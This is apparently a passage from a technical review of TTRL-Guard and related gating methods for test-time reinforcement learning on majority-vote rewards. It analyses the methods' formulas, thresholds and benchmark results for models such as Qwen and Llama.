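Lin and colleagues built three interventions around the flip rate and the vote share, which they call the match rate. Together these form TTRL-Guard.

1. **Flip-rate weighting** multiplies a question's influence by $1 - 0.5\,\text{FR}$. A factor of 0.7 also applies if the vote share is above 0.6 while the flip rate is above 0.3, which they regard as a sign that a correct answer is being suppressed. A factor of 0.85 applies instead if the flip rate has never exceeded 0.3, the question has at least five steps of history and its average vote share over the last five is above 0.6. This second factor can apply only a limited number of times.

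2. **Minority-preserving sampling** starts when the flip rate is above 0.3. It gives a small positive reward to every answer other than the majority one that has at least 8 votes. The loss from this reward gets up to 30 percent of the total weight, in proportion to the flip rate, and the ordinary majority-vote loss gets the rest. It stops when the flip rate drops, and for good after three steps in a row below the threshold.

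3. **Sparse updating** skips a question with probability 0.7 if its flip rate has exceeded 0.3 at some point, it has at least five steps of history, and its average vote share over the last five is above 0.5. It targets questions that had a contest and then settled. No more than a quarter of the questions can be skipped in one step, and because skipping is random, a question can still recover.

With a window of five steps, the flip rate can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Every threshold from 0.2 to just under 0.4 therefore gives the same rule, so the paper's finding that the method is robust between 0.2 and 0.4 mostly follows from the window size. The weight can't fall below 0.35, so the paper's floor of 0.1 never applies.

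In Q4, one of the four invented questions, the two leading answers are close enough that the majority would change in about three of every eight steps, so the first two interventions would often apply. If minority-preserving sampling ran at its full 30 percent, the advantage of a correct rollout would drop from +1.21 to +0.63, and that of a rollout with the main wrong answer would rise from −0.83 to −0.16. This slows the shift toward the leading answer, which hurts here because that answer is correct, but would help if the correct answer were the runner-up.

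Q3's majority answer is wrong but almost never changes. Its flip rate stays at zero, so neither minority-preserving sampling nor sparse updating ever starts. Only the factor of 0.85 applies, as it does to Q1, whose majority is correct. Q2 usually gets no intervention at first, because its wrong answer has too large a lead to flip and too few votes to count as overconfident.

### Does the weight act on the reward or the loss?

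The paper multiplies the reward by the flip-rate weight in its method description, but multiplies the question's loss by it in the final training objective. GRPO cancels any factor common to all of a question's rewards, so flip-rate weighting would have no effect if the code applied the weight only to the rewards.

The loss version would work as intended and appears in the formula that combines all three parts, so it is probably the one that matters. The accuracy scores don't confirm this. Flip-rate weighting alone raised the four-benchmark average by 1.0 to 3.0 points, but gains this small could partly be noise between runs.

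Minority-preserving sampling has the same problem with scale. GRPO calculates this method's loss separately, with a small reward for minority answers and 0 for everything else, so dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards turns the small reward into full-sized advantages. Only the 30 percent limit keeps the effect small.

The abstract states that the method reduces the weight of at-risk updates as the flip rate declines, but the formula reduces it as the flip rate rises. Under the formula, when the model has just settled on a wrong answer to a question, that question returns to nearly full weight, and the method has to rely on sparse updating to catch it.

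### Results of TTRL-Guard

The table gives average pass@1, in percent, over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500. Lin and colleagues average five runs but don't report how much the runs varied. CoVerRL, a rival method, trains the model to verify answers as well as generate them.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 17.3 | 36.3 | 19.3 |
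| Plain majority voting | 24.1 | 42.3 | 57.6 |
| CoVerRL | 27.6 | 43.3 | 58.0 |
| SCOPE | 29.6 | 42.0 | 59.5 |
| Flip-rate weighting only | 27.1 | 44.6 | 58.6 |
| Minority-preserving sampling only | 27.6 | 44.1 | 59.5 |
| Sparse updating only | 26.8 | 43.6 | 59.0 |
| TTRL-Guard (all three) | 29.2 | 45.5 | 59.7 |

TTRL-Guard beat plain voting on all three models, by 2.1 to 5.1 points. Its most prominent result is a 54 percent relative improvement on AIME 2025 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 15.6 to 24.1 percent, or about two and a half more problems solved. Without AIME 2025, that model's average gain falls from 3.2 points to 1.4.

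SCOPE, which weights votes by confidence, beat TTRL-Guard on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by only 0.4 points on average across the four benchmarks. But on MATH-500, by far the largest of them, it scored 61.7 percent to TTRL-Guard's 57.3. Lin and colleagues stress that TTRL-Guard needs no external confidence estimator. This is not much of an advantage over SCOPE, because Wang and colleagues calculate its confidence from the model's own token probabilities.

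For Llama on MATH-500, TTRL-Guard cut the share of questions that degraded, including marginal cases, from 60.2 to 28.0 percent. This fits the rise in pass@1, although the counts come from the same classification as before. Lin and colleagues also treat the timing of the flip rate as causal evidence for their explanation, but the timing shows only that the accuracy advantage appeared after the flip rate fell. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AMC, the final advantage over plain voting was 1.4 points, or about one problem.

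According to the TTRL-Guard paper, the method works best when the untrained model solves 30 to 70 percent of the questions, and settings chosen for one dataset may hurt performance on another.

### Five ways to set a threshold

TTRL-Guard evaluates each question using its history. A gate could also use a fixed threshold, one that rises during training, a ranking of the questions in a batch, or confidence from a frozen earlier model.

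| Rule | What it needs | What it catches | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off | The current vote | Narrow or scattered votes, mainly early in training | Lets in more wrong answers as agreement rises |
| Rising cut-off | The average agreement so far | Questions whose agreement lags behind the rest | Is most lenient while the races are still open |
| Rank within the batch | Several questions in each batch | The least certain questions, even if all agreement rises | Passes the same fraction however good or bad the batch is |
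| History of the question | Repeated visits to each question | Majority answers that have changed | Misses wrong answers that never change |
| Frozen earlier model | One extra round of sampling | Doubt that later training would hide | Keeps the earlier model's confident errors and misses later progress |

Most language model experiments with gates use a fixed cut-off, including Yan and colleagues' threshold sweep. Their gate improved the labels most early in training, which fits the idea that a fixed cut-off becomes less selective as agreement rises. This rule is the simplest to interpret and may be good enough for a short run.

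FreeMatch, an image method, raises its cut-off as the model becomes more confident. None of the language model methods described so far does this, so its effect on majority-vote rewards is untested in these experiments. The case for a rising cut-off is weaker here than for images, because FreeMatch's model becomes more confident partly by learning from true labels, while a model trained on its own votes becomes more confident whether or not it is learning. A cut-off that follows average agreement would also rise when the model settles on wrong answers to many questions, and would then reject a question like Q4 that is still undecided. If the early race matters as much as the multiple-choice experiments suggest, a strict cut-off at the start would make more sense than a lenient one.

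A gate that ranks the questions in each batch by vote share and passes the top half keeps coverage constant. On the four invented questions, it would pass Q1 and Q3, the same two as Yan and colleagues' gate. When many questions have a vote share of 1, it would also choose among questions that produce no reward-driven update. No experiment described so far uses this exact rule, but Yang and colleagues test two related ones in their method, DistriTTRL.

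The first method sorts rollouts by confidence relative to the rest of the batch. At each step, it fits two overlapping bell curves to the rollouts' confidence scores, one for high confidence and one for low. It also includes scores from earlier steps, shifted by the difference between the average centres of the curves then and now, so that the model's general rise in confidence doesn't distort the comparison. It then finds the most common answer among a question's low-confidence rollouts, removes that answer from the high-confidence group, and takes the pseudo-label from what remains. As described, this procedure would discard the correct answer to an easy question whenever it was the most common answer in both groups. The results show no sign of such damage, so the code may contain a safeguard that the description leaves out.

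The second rule reduces the weight of questions with too few distinct answers. If the number of distinct answers $D$ is at most a tenth of the number of rollouts, the question's advantages are multiplied by

$$\frac{e^{D}}{\sum_k e^{D_k}}$$

where the sum covers all the questions in the batch. Questions with more distinct answers keep a weight of 1. With 64 rollouts the limit is 6. A question with 6 distinct answers that shares a batch with one that has 7 gets a weight of at most 0.27, while the other gets 1. If the batch contains a question with 20 distinct answers, the weight is practically zero. The rule therefore works as a relative gate, but it holds back questions with high agreement, the opposite of a confidence threshold.

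Across five models and three benchmarks, adding this diversity rule to a confidence-weighted vote raised average accuracy by 0.1 to 0.9 points. Replacing the weighted vote with the bell-curve procedure added another 0.1 to 0.9 points. The vote share also rose more slowly and ended lower than under plain voting. Both gains are small, and the second comparison changes the voting rule along with the correction for drift, so it doesn't isolate the correction's effect.

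Sparse updating, the closest thing in TTRL-Guard to a hard gate, uses a question's history and gained 1.3 to 2.7 points over plain voting when used alone. In a test on MATH-500, the best window was five steps. Shorter windows reacted to random changes, and longer ones reacted too late. The rule can act only after a question has come up at least five times. That happens easily in the 30 to 60 passes that Lin and colleagues used, but not when a model sees each of 14,000 questions only once or twice. The cache in PC-Dr.DPO, by Wang and colleagues, also uses a question's history, but it keeps the first unanimous answer instead of re-examining it.

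Confidence measured with a frozen earlier model can't rise because of training. Yu and colleagues saw a collapse when they recomputed RESTRAIN's question weights during training. This is the most direct evidence from language models for freezing confidence, although RESTRAIN's weights are graded and part of a larger method, not a simple gate.

Yu and colleagues also tested a baseline that freezes the labels themselves, using majority answers computed in advance. For Qwen3-4B-Base trained on about 14,000 mathematics questions, frozen labels averaged 43.1 percent over six benchmarks and live labels 42.2. For OctoThinker, the averages were 32.8 and 30.6. On 5,000 synthetic questions, frozen labels did slightly worse, at 41.4 percent versus 41.8. Freezing a label stops the feedback from turning a correct majority into a wrong one, but it also prevents a wrong label from improving as the model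 does. A frozen gate with live labels would avoid the second problem, but it would rely on a confidence score that may no longer apply to the current majority answer. A program could check for that by withholding the reward whenever the majority answer differs from the frozen model's, but this would also block every correction.
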